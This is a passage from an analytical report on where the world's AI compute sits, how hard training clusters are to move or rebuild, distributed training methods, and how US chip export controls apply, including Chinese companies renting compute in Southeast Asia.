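Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent of the total.

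The 71 per cent is close to the customs estimate of 72 per cent only by coincidence. The five companies own many data centres in Europe and Asia, which count towards their share but not the American one. Many of the chips in the United States belong to other companies, including SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the cloud company CoreWeave.

Chip sellers don't publish who bought what, so Epoch AI (2026) estimates the shares. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against the companies' reported spending on equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that some chips have joint owners, that a significant minority belongs to buyers it cannot name, and that weeks or months can pass between a sale and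 a working cluster. The unit is also imperfect because it compares chips by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, while real performance also depends on memory and software.

China's share depends heavily on how it is measured. The ownership estimate of 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The customs estimate is twice as high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, tried to count all the compute Chinese developers could use, wherever it was and however they got it, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 14 per cent of a world stock of 20 million. But ChinaTalk was confident of its number only to within a factor of ten, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they smuggle or rent.

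Most frontier developers rent as well. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Mostly whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
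| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Its own |

These are median estimates, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, less than a third of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that frontier labs use less than half of it. Not all of the 6 million was for training, since OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research and training.

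Although the United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute, other countries could still have enough for a frontier developer. An 18 per cent share of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 3.6 million, twice what OpenAI was using. But a developer might struggle to use those chips, because they are spread over dozens of countries and most already have users. To train abroad, it would need a large number of them in one place, or in a few places with fast connections.

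Renting also makes a developer depend on the owner's decisions. OpenAI can get capacity in Norway without buying any chips, but only if a cloud company has built there and agrees to rent it out. If the cloud company is American, the US government can put pressure on it. In November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk.

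Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that cloud companies must obey both their home country and the country where a data centre stands. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, police can demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. The host government has more direct power, since it can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. A developer that trains in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore still has to deal with the American government as well as the Malaysian one.

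### Who can cut off the supply

Control over the supply of AI chips can't be measured as a percentage, because it depends on who could refuse to sell and whether the buyer has an alternative. Besides Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and ASML's lithography machines from the Netherlands, an AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, joined to the processor in a single package. Each of these steps has very few suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three of the critical inputs: TSMC's advanced wafers, its packaging, and the memory.

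Nvidia is less dominant than it was. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But this doesn't give a foreign government much of an alternative, because Google, Amazon and AMD are also American and their chips also depend on TSMC.

The main supplier outside this chain is Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A country that lost access to American designs could not replace them with Huawei's at close to the same scale, even if China were willing to export them.

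Taiwan and the Netherlands have as much physical control over the chip supply chain as the United States does, and Washington depends on their cooperation or on rules that reach foreign factories. In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, tightened the checks on chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung then began to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. The same BIS rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, so whether a chip can go to these countries depends partly on the buyer's nationality.

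*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, which gives the United States more leverage over where the chips go. A buyer refused by one supplier can't easily find another with spare stock.

Control over supply has two limits. First, it applies only to chips that have not yet been delivered, so a government with a working cluster can keep running it after deliveries stop. Second, the United States depends on the same factories as everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, but a blockade of Taiwan would hurt American developers too.

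### How quickly the shares could change

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, existing chips will soon provide only a small share of total computing power.

As an illustration, not a forecast, if the world has 100 units of AI compute today, the stock and annual sales both grow 2.5 times a year, and nobody retires any chips, there would be 250 units in a year and 625 in two years. Of those, 150 and 525 respectively have not yet been sold today.

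| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Part of it not yet sold today | none | 60% | 84% |
| US share if 72% of new sales go there | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| US share if half of new sales go there | 72% | 59% | 54% |

In the last row, the United States starts with 72 units and gains half of the 525 new ones, for a total of about 335 out of 625. Its share falls from 72 to about 54 per cent without any chip leaving the country. The share would drop below half within two years if the United States received less than about 46 per cent of new sales. Retiring old chips would speed up the decline, since most of them are American. Slower growth would delay it. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year and half of new sales went abroad, the United States would still have about 60 per cent after two years.

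Whether so many chips will go elsewhere is uncertain. The Federal Reserve adds up the clusters that companies and governments have announced for completion by 2030, leaving out China because it had too little information. By this count, the American share of capacity falls from 83 per cent in July 2025 to 54 per cent. The totals appear to include the Abu Dhabi campus and a rumoured Meta campus in the United States that Epoch AI rates as unlikely, which together would make up about half of the planned capacity. Without these two, the American share would still fall, to 58 per cent. But that assumes the other announcements are all equally realistic, and many of them have no firm date.

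There are also reasons for new chips to keep going to the United States. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that cloud companies first put their best training chips near the American developers who wanted them. Developers elsewhere could use those clusters remotely with little loss of speed, so their demand did not lead to many clusters abroad. The Carnegie Endowment says American projects have moved faster than those in most other countries, but it calls the lead fragile because electricity, permits and political opposition are becoming bigger obstacles.

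The faster the world's stock of AI chips grows, the more valuable the power to direct new chips becomes. A country that holds 5 per cent of the world's compute and receives no more chips would have 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two, even if everything it owned kept working. Chips will stay concentrated in the United States only while new ones keep going there. For a developer that wants to train abroad two years from now, where chips are today therefore matters less than who will get the next deliveries and how soon they can have a building with power ready.

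## How hard it is to move or rebuild a training cluster

According to the third premise, nobody can quickly move frontier compute or rebuild it in another country. This is true of the largest clusters running today, mainly because a new site needs a huge supply of electricity, which often takes two years or more to get. It is less true of future clusters, which companies could build in any of several countries with little delay. Companies can also send the model itself to another country in minutes.

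### Why the chips sit together

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 25 chips. Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and running averages of its recent adjustments, which brings the total to about 14 TB, or 175 chips.

Developers therefore split each copy of the model across many chips. The model runs layer by layer, and chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this hundreds or thousands of times in each training step, in which they process a batch of text and adjust the weights. A delay of a few milliseconds each time would add seconds to every step, so these chips sit in the same rack or close by.

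To get through the data faster, developers train many copies of the model at once, each on a different part of the batch. Each copy produces its own adjustments, and the chips average them at the end of the step so that the copies stay identical. This exchange is hard to manage at frontier scale even inside one data centre, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out.

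No copy of the model can start the next training step until the slowest one finishes, so a single faulty chip can hold up thousands. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Because the chips compute and wait at the same time, the site's power use could also jump or drop by tens of megawatts in an instant, which the electricity supply has to be able to handle.

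Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the computing equipment's power use. Satellite images of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, showed 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The site has since grown several times larger.

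### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. In early November 2026 it put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, and it has since raised that estimate to 1,246. A 1,000-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

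| Site | Country | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 MW | 81,000 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 per cent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also notes that a site's computing power isn't necessarily all used for one training run. Colossus 2, for example, is used by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

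In early November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The newer estimate for Colossus 2 lowers that to about 5.5 per cent. Judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site also uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. The Ulanqab site is larger, and its operator says it handles training, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The biggest foreign site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data was in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI expected it to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October, a third of Colossus 2's current size.

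A smaller site can still do a lot of training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about two days on all of Colossus 2 and about five weeks at Horinger, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Many countries could therefore host a run large enough to fall under those laws, but far fewer could host one that keeps up with the leading developers.

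Keeping up with the largest sites gets harder quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. If its growth continued at that rate, the record would be about eleven times as high after two years. The construction projects in Epoch AI's June data imply slower growth, with a record of about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Even so, a copy of today's Colossus 2 that opened abroad then would have only 40 per cent of the leading site's computing capacity.

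### Moving the model, the chips and the site

A link that carries 100 gigabits a second could send the trillion-weight model's 2 TB in about 160 seconds. To continue a half-finished training run, a developer would need all 14 TB, which would take about 19 minutes. Fifteen trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, at four bytes each, would take another 80 minutes. A company could therefore stop a run in Texas in the morning and restart it abroad that afternoon, if a suitable cluster were waiting there. Switching to different chips would require software changes and could add weeks.

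The chips are heavy but not especially hard to transport. By June 2026 Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's standard racks hold 72 chips and weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so the chips would fill about 6,100 racks weighing about 8,500 tonnes in total. A large cargo aircraft could carry them in roughly 80 flights, which would take weeks rather than years. This estimate leaves out the network cables and cooling equipment, as well as the American export licence the move would need.

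Building the site takes much longer. SpaceXAI started clearing land for Colossus 2, beside an existing building, at the end of February 2025. The first 239 megawatts were running less than eight months later, and the site reached 946 megawatts in under sixteen months, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. A large cluster therefore doesn't always take years to build, but few projects have gone this fast. Horinger's first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts.

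Starting with an empty building would save only some of this time. Epoch AI normally assumes it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to install the racks, the network and everything else inside before operation starts.

SpaceXAI kept the chips for Colossus 2 in Tennessee but put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly. It may have chosen Mississippi because approval was faster there, which would make this regulatory arbitrage on a small scale.

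### What a delay costs

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates the financial cost of delays in getting a data centre running. It models the returns on a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates, India and Germany. The model covers the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, as well as how long it takes to get a site running in each country. It assumes that the owner earns $10 per hour of use from a new chip and less as the chip ages, keeps the chips busy 70 per cent of the time, and replaces them every four years. It discounts future income by about 6 per cent a year.

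On these assumptions, the American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
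| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Time to power (the time from the decision to build until the site has electricity and can run) matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the main version of the model, so doubling its price has a limited effect. Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and they cost much the same everywhere.

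The loss from a year's delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. If $10 billion arrives a year late and income loses about 6 per cent of its value for each year of delay, the loss is about $570 million, close to the model's result. The model doesn't include an estimate of what a frontier developer would lose if rivals released better AI models during the delay, so the developer's cost is probably higher.

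A developer that moved its existing chips would lose income from the day it switched them off. At the model's prices, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 would earn about $2.2 billion a month, so six months without power would cost about $13 billion. No company would switch off a large cluster to avoid a law like California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but it might consider it if a government banned the training altogether.

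Foreign countries compete better in the model when the project is new construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months to start running in the UAE, leaving aside the effects of the war with Iran, and 24 months in the United States. Their estimates for most of the other countries are between 24 and 36 months, but South Korea's is 40 and Germany's is 42. In the model, a project in the UAE is worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, and a one-year delay in the United States would also put it behind Finland, Canada and India.

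These rankings depend on small differences between uncertain numbers. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in the estimates for countries other than the United States. The estimates are also for a 100-megawatt site, which is less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. The more reliable finding is that a company that has not started building could choose among several countries without giving up much time or money, provided it could get the chips.

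A developer that moved abroad would still face the shortage of electrical equipment. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. The turbine maker GE Vernova has sold everything it can produce through 2028, and buyers in Finland and Ohio order from the same few manufacturers. Some governments can, however, shorten the wait for a grid connection. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while an American project has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners.

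Slow permitting is more likely than safety paperwork to push new clusters out of the United States. A local data-centre ban that delayed a developer by a year would harm the developer far more than having to publish a safety framework.

### Distance from users

Training doesn't have to happen near customers, so a developer can do it wherever there is spare power. American developers already do this within the United States, in places such as Abilene, a small city in west Texas, and New Carlisle, a small town in Indiana.

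In the Carnegie model, owners use new chips mainly for training and later switch them to inference. Distance from users could then reduce a remote site's earnings, although it matters little for most uses. A signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Abu Dhabi through optical fibre, while a chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer. The delay matters more for live speech.

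Rental prices also suggest that customers don't pay much extra for a nearby data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared Google's and Amazon's prices for H100-generation chips in January 2026. Prices in most of the countries in their model were within 10 per cent of each other. The exception was South Korea, where they were 23 per cent higher.

### Training across several sites

The strongest objection to the third premise is that a frontier run may not need one giant cluster. Chips that share a copy of the model would still have to sit close together, but different copies could be in different cities or countries. But keeping the copies identical is hard. If two sites exchanged 2 TB over the 100-gigabit link after every step, each exchange would take 160 seconds. A step typically takes seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

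One solution is for sites to exchange updates less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Every site starts with the same weights, trains its own copy independently for, say, 500 steps, and then calculates how much each weight has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the original weights and start again from the result. The exchange still takes 160 seconds, but spread over 500 steps it adds only about 0.3 seconds per step.

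The sites' copies of the model become different from one another between exchanges, which could make the final model worse. In the first experiments, with eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million weights, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training. A later version sends the weights in portions while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, went further by letting the sites work at different speeds. Their team at Google trained a model with 12 billion weights in four regions of the United States, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The links between the regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training across sites, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained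 in a single data centre. If a site failed, the others could carry on, and sites with different generations of chips could work together.

A trillion-weight model would strain such links much more. Sending its weights once would take between 53 minutes and more than two hours. A developer would need to use faster links, compress the data or exchange it even less often. It is not yet clear how much harm the less frequent exchanges would do to a model of that size.

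The largest publicly known run of this kind is probably the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights released in March 2026. Participants trained it together over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly 1/200 of the state laws' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which frontier runs exceed.

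Companies with private fibre networks are much further along, because they have enough bandwidth to exchange data at every step. Eighty of the 100-gigabit links would carry 2 TB in two seconds, and a large company can buy or build that much capacity. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Microsoft has since connected its large sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on shared training runs. But each of these companies relied on a network built for the purpose, and no leading developer appears to have reported a frontier run that crossed a national border.

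Splitting a training run across several sites makes it easier to find electricity. Hyperdimensional suggests that a developer might need 2 gigawatts at each of five sites instead of 10 gigawatts at one. Splitting could also help hide a run, since each smaller site might stay below the size at which a cloud company has to check its customer. The developer would still need as many chips in total, and probably a few more to make up for lost efficiency. It would take about 18 sites the size of Horinger to match Colossus 2. Multi-site training therefore helps most when a country or company already has plenty of chips in scattered places, and it doesn't help one that cannot buy chips.

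### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, and then scoring them. The chips producing one attempt don't need to exchange data with the chips producing another. They only need a recent copy of the weights, and they send back text. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would be about 400 megabytes, which the 100-gigabit link could carry in a fraction of a second.

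A central cluster uses the scores to adjust the weights and sends out new copies. Meanwhile, the other sites can keep making attempts with slightly old weights, although these become less useful if the weights are too old. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, using chips from contributors in many parts of the world.

A frontier developer could keep its central cluster in Texas and produce most of the reinforcement learning attempts in Norway or Malaysia. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of frontier training, more of that training can move to sites too small for pretraining. This weakens the third premise, even if pretraining stays where it is.

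### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining shows how fast a computing industry can move when forced to. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In April 2021 China had about 46 per cent of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The Chinese government began a crackdown on mining in May, and by July Cambridge's figure for China was zero. Between April and August the American share rose from about 17 to 35 per cent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 per cent.

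Some of the industry stayed in China without showing up in these numbers. Cambridge locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, which miners can disguise. In September China's share was back at about 22 per cent, which probably means that many miners had stayed and hidden. The move also cut the world's total mining power by about half between May and July, and it didn't recover until around the end of the year.

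Bitcoin mining used very roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at the time, so China's share would have needed about 5 gigawatts, four times as much as Colossus 2 uses for computing. Lack of power alone therefore can't explain why an AI cluster would be slower to move.

The main difference between mining machines and a training cluster is that each mining machine works alone and needs little data. An owner could send a thousand to Texas and another thousand to Kazakhstan, and each would earn money as soon as someone plugged it in. A typical machine weighed about 15 kilograms, used about 3 kilowatts and could run in a shed with fans. A rack of Nvidia's current chips uses around 120 kilowatts, needs liquid cooling and is of little use for pretraining a frontier model until thousands of others are running beside it. Miners could also use small amounts of spare power all over the world,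 while a large cluster needs hundreds of megawatts in one place. They also didn't need the US government's permission to take their machines out of China.

Producing attempts for reinforcement learning is more like bitcoin mining, because separate groups of chips can work alone and send back little data. But even those chips need better buildings than mining machines do. Lake Mariner, a former power station site in New York State where a company had been mining bitcoin, now also houses chips for Anthropic. The site already had a large grid connection. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the AI data centre took from around October 2024 until the end of October 2026 to reach 210 megawatts.

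## US chip export controls and Chinese training abroad

The fourth premise is that US export controls stop others from building frontier clusters without permission. This is largely true of Chinese companies, and since November 2026 the controls have also covered much of the computing power they rent abroad. But a British, Japanese or Indian company can buy the same chips for a data centre at home without a licence, and an American developer can send its own chips to any of those countries. The controls are therefore much narrower than this premise implies, although BIS can widen them at short notice.

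### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and technology, whether or not they are sold. Sending a server from Texas to Norway is an export, and sending it on from Norway to Turkey is a reexport. If the server stays in Norway but its user or purpose changes, that can be a "transfer (in-country)", which may also need a licence.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but US export controls still cover them through a rule on foreign products made with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips when it overhauled the controls in November. A Taiwanese factory needs a licence to ship Nvidia chips directly to Kazakhstan, just as a warehouse in Texas would.

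Disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country, according to an overview of the controls by the chip industry association SEMI (2026). The disclosure can happen in an email, a training session or a factory tour. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

For years, BIS's widely cited advice was that cloud services fell outside the regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An engineer in Beijing could therefore run a training job on a chip in Malaysia without the chip counting as an export to China.

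### Destination, headquarters and end use

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A:5 is the most favoured. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, including much of the Middle East. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. For advanced chips, BIS treats Macau like a D:5 country.

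Licence rules for chips can depend on where the chips go, who the buyer's parent company is, or what the buyer does with them.

| Type of rule | What triggers it | A sale that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The country where the chips will be | Any sale to a data centre in Kazakhstan, which is in D:1 |
| Headquarters | The home country of the buyer or its ultimate parent | A sale to a Norwegian subsidiary of ByteDance |
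| End use | What the data centre does with the chips | A sale to a Norwegian company that, as the seller knows, will rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance |

A seller has to check a shipment against all of these rules. An ordinary Norwegian company can buy Nvidia chips without a licence because Norway is not a restricted destination. But ByteDance cannot avoid the controls by setting up a company in Oslo, and the Norwegian company cannot buy chips for ByteDance.

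### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which came much closer to what the fourth premise describes. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then relaxed this requirement according to the three tiers of countries mentioned earlier. Companies from the United States and the eighteen most favoured countries could build fairly freely within that group. Arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. The countries in between, which included Switzerland, Poland, India and Singapore, were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting chips in approved data centres. A customer there could also buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

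American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build in those middle countries if they met three conditions. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, put no more than a quarter of it outside the United States and the eighteen favoured countries, and put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

Epoch AI estimates that Google, for example, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under these conditions, Google would have had to keep 2.5 million of them at home. It could have placed up to 1.25 million in less favoured countries, with at most 350,000 in any one of them. The 2.5 million it could have placed abroad is more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using for all its work. The rule would have kept most American compute at home without making frontier training abroad impossible.

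It also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models. The requirement could have affected a developer that moved only its training workload, since the partly trained model would have to move too. The November 2026 overhaul removed the requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip industry and allied governments had protested against it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure about older requirements that the rule had moved or rewritten. Since the rule's formal repeal in November 2026, no export rule has required an American company to keep a particular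 share of its compute at home.

### Where an American developer can send chips

The Federal Register's July 2026 *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out what BIS was enforcing. The regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but BIS applied it only to shipments to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies anywhere with a parent in D:5 or Macau. It did not apply the requirement to countries in those three groups that were also in A:5 or A:6, another list of fairly trusted countries.

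According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. An American developer could supply the remaining countries, roughly 150, without one. These included every large economy in Western Europe, as well as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India.

The list has grown slightly since then. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, replaced the worldwide requirement with one for specific countries. It kept the D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations and added Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries mentioned earlier, because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

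| Where the chips would go | American developer | Local company |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, the EU, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India | No licence | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence |
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for approved companies | No licence for approved companies and government agencies |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan | Licence | Licence |
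| China | Licence | Licence |

The table covers only a developer that uses the chips itself. A developer that rented a large number of them to a Chinese company would need a licence even in Canada.

In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a new data centre, a one-year delay in the United States was enough to make Finland, Canada and India more attractive. An American developer could send chips to all three without a licence. It would still need a site with power and enough chips, which are in short supply. But current export controls would not prevent it from building its next cluster in Finland to avoid an American rule.

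The fourth premise is also about non-American companies. A French developer can buy chips for a cluster in France, and a Japanese cloud company can buy them to rent to anyone except large Chinese customers. Money, electricity and Nvidia's backlog of orders limit what these companies can build. The US government could limit it too, but does not currently require them to apply for permission.

### How BIS could widen the controls

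BIS can change export controls quickly. It announced the November rule on the 15th, put it into effect on the 19th, and asked for comments only afterwards. Export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait. The November rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

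WilmerHale describes a new provision that lets BIS tell an individual company it needs a licence to send particular items to particular buyers or destinations, without changing the rules for a whole country. If BIS learned that a developer was about to ship 100,000 chips to Finland, it could tell the developer that it needed a licence, provided BIS could tie the shipment to the risks the rule addresses.

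In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about possibly restricting data centres that US companies operate abroad, but says it is unclear how the comments might become policy. Such a restriction would fill the largest gap in the fourth premise.

Buying chips from other designers would do little to get around wider controls. Under the November rule, a factory anywhere in the world needs a licence to deliver certain advanced AI chips unless the designer has BIS approval or qualifies for authorised status. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify, even though Israel is a close American ally, so those without approval face immediate disruption. A country that lost access to Nvidia's chips couldn't simply pay a local company to design replacements and have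 them made in Taiwan.

Wider controls, however, would reduce American chip companies' sales and annoy allies, and a similar reaction preceded the end of the Diffusion Rule. The administration is not united either. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The fourth premise would therefore be more accurate as a claim that Washington could stop most foreign frontier clusters. For now it has chosen to do so mainly in China and in countries from which chips might be diverted there.

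### Chinese training in Malaysia and Singapore

Chinese developers have had the strongest reason to get around the controls. The National Law Review article lists three ways they could get advanced computing power before November 2026: renting chips in other countries, designing their own chips for foreign factories to make, and having chips diverted through third countries. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025.

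The clearest known case of training moving abroad is Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, including Singapore and Malaysia. According to the newspaper, the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Chinese companies typically rented from data centres that foreign companies owned and ran. DeepSeek was an exception. It trained in China, having built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened.

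The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own. The chips would equal about 82,000 H100s by BIS's performance measure. They could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The newspaper had earlier reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was getting access to about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia.

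These reports rely heavily on unnamed people and on documents that the newspapers saw. The Financial Times attributed its account of Alibaba and ByteDance to two people with direct knowledge. Neither company publishes where it trains its models, and there is no public figure for how much of the training of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao took place in foreign data centres. A contract for 36,000 chips doesn't show what the customer uses them for, and ByteDance also needs a great deal of computing power to run its chatbots and choose videos for TikTok users.

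There is better evidence that Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale. The National Law Review article describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also says that companies from restricted countries had been able to rent capacity in Southeast Asia under the earlier rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited export control loopholes "for years", but he has long campaigned for tighter controls and gave no figures. ChinaTalk counted 0.7 million H100-equivalents in Johor and Batam in 2026, which is only an upper bound on the Chinese share of the growth in Southeast Asia because other customers use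 those sites too.

### Why the training moved

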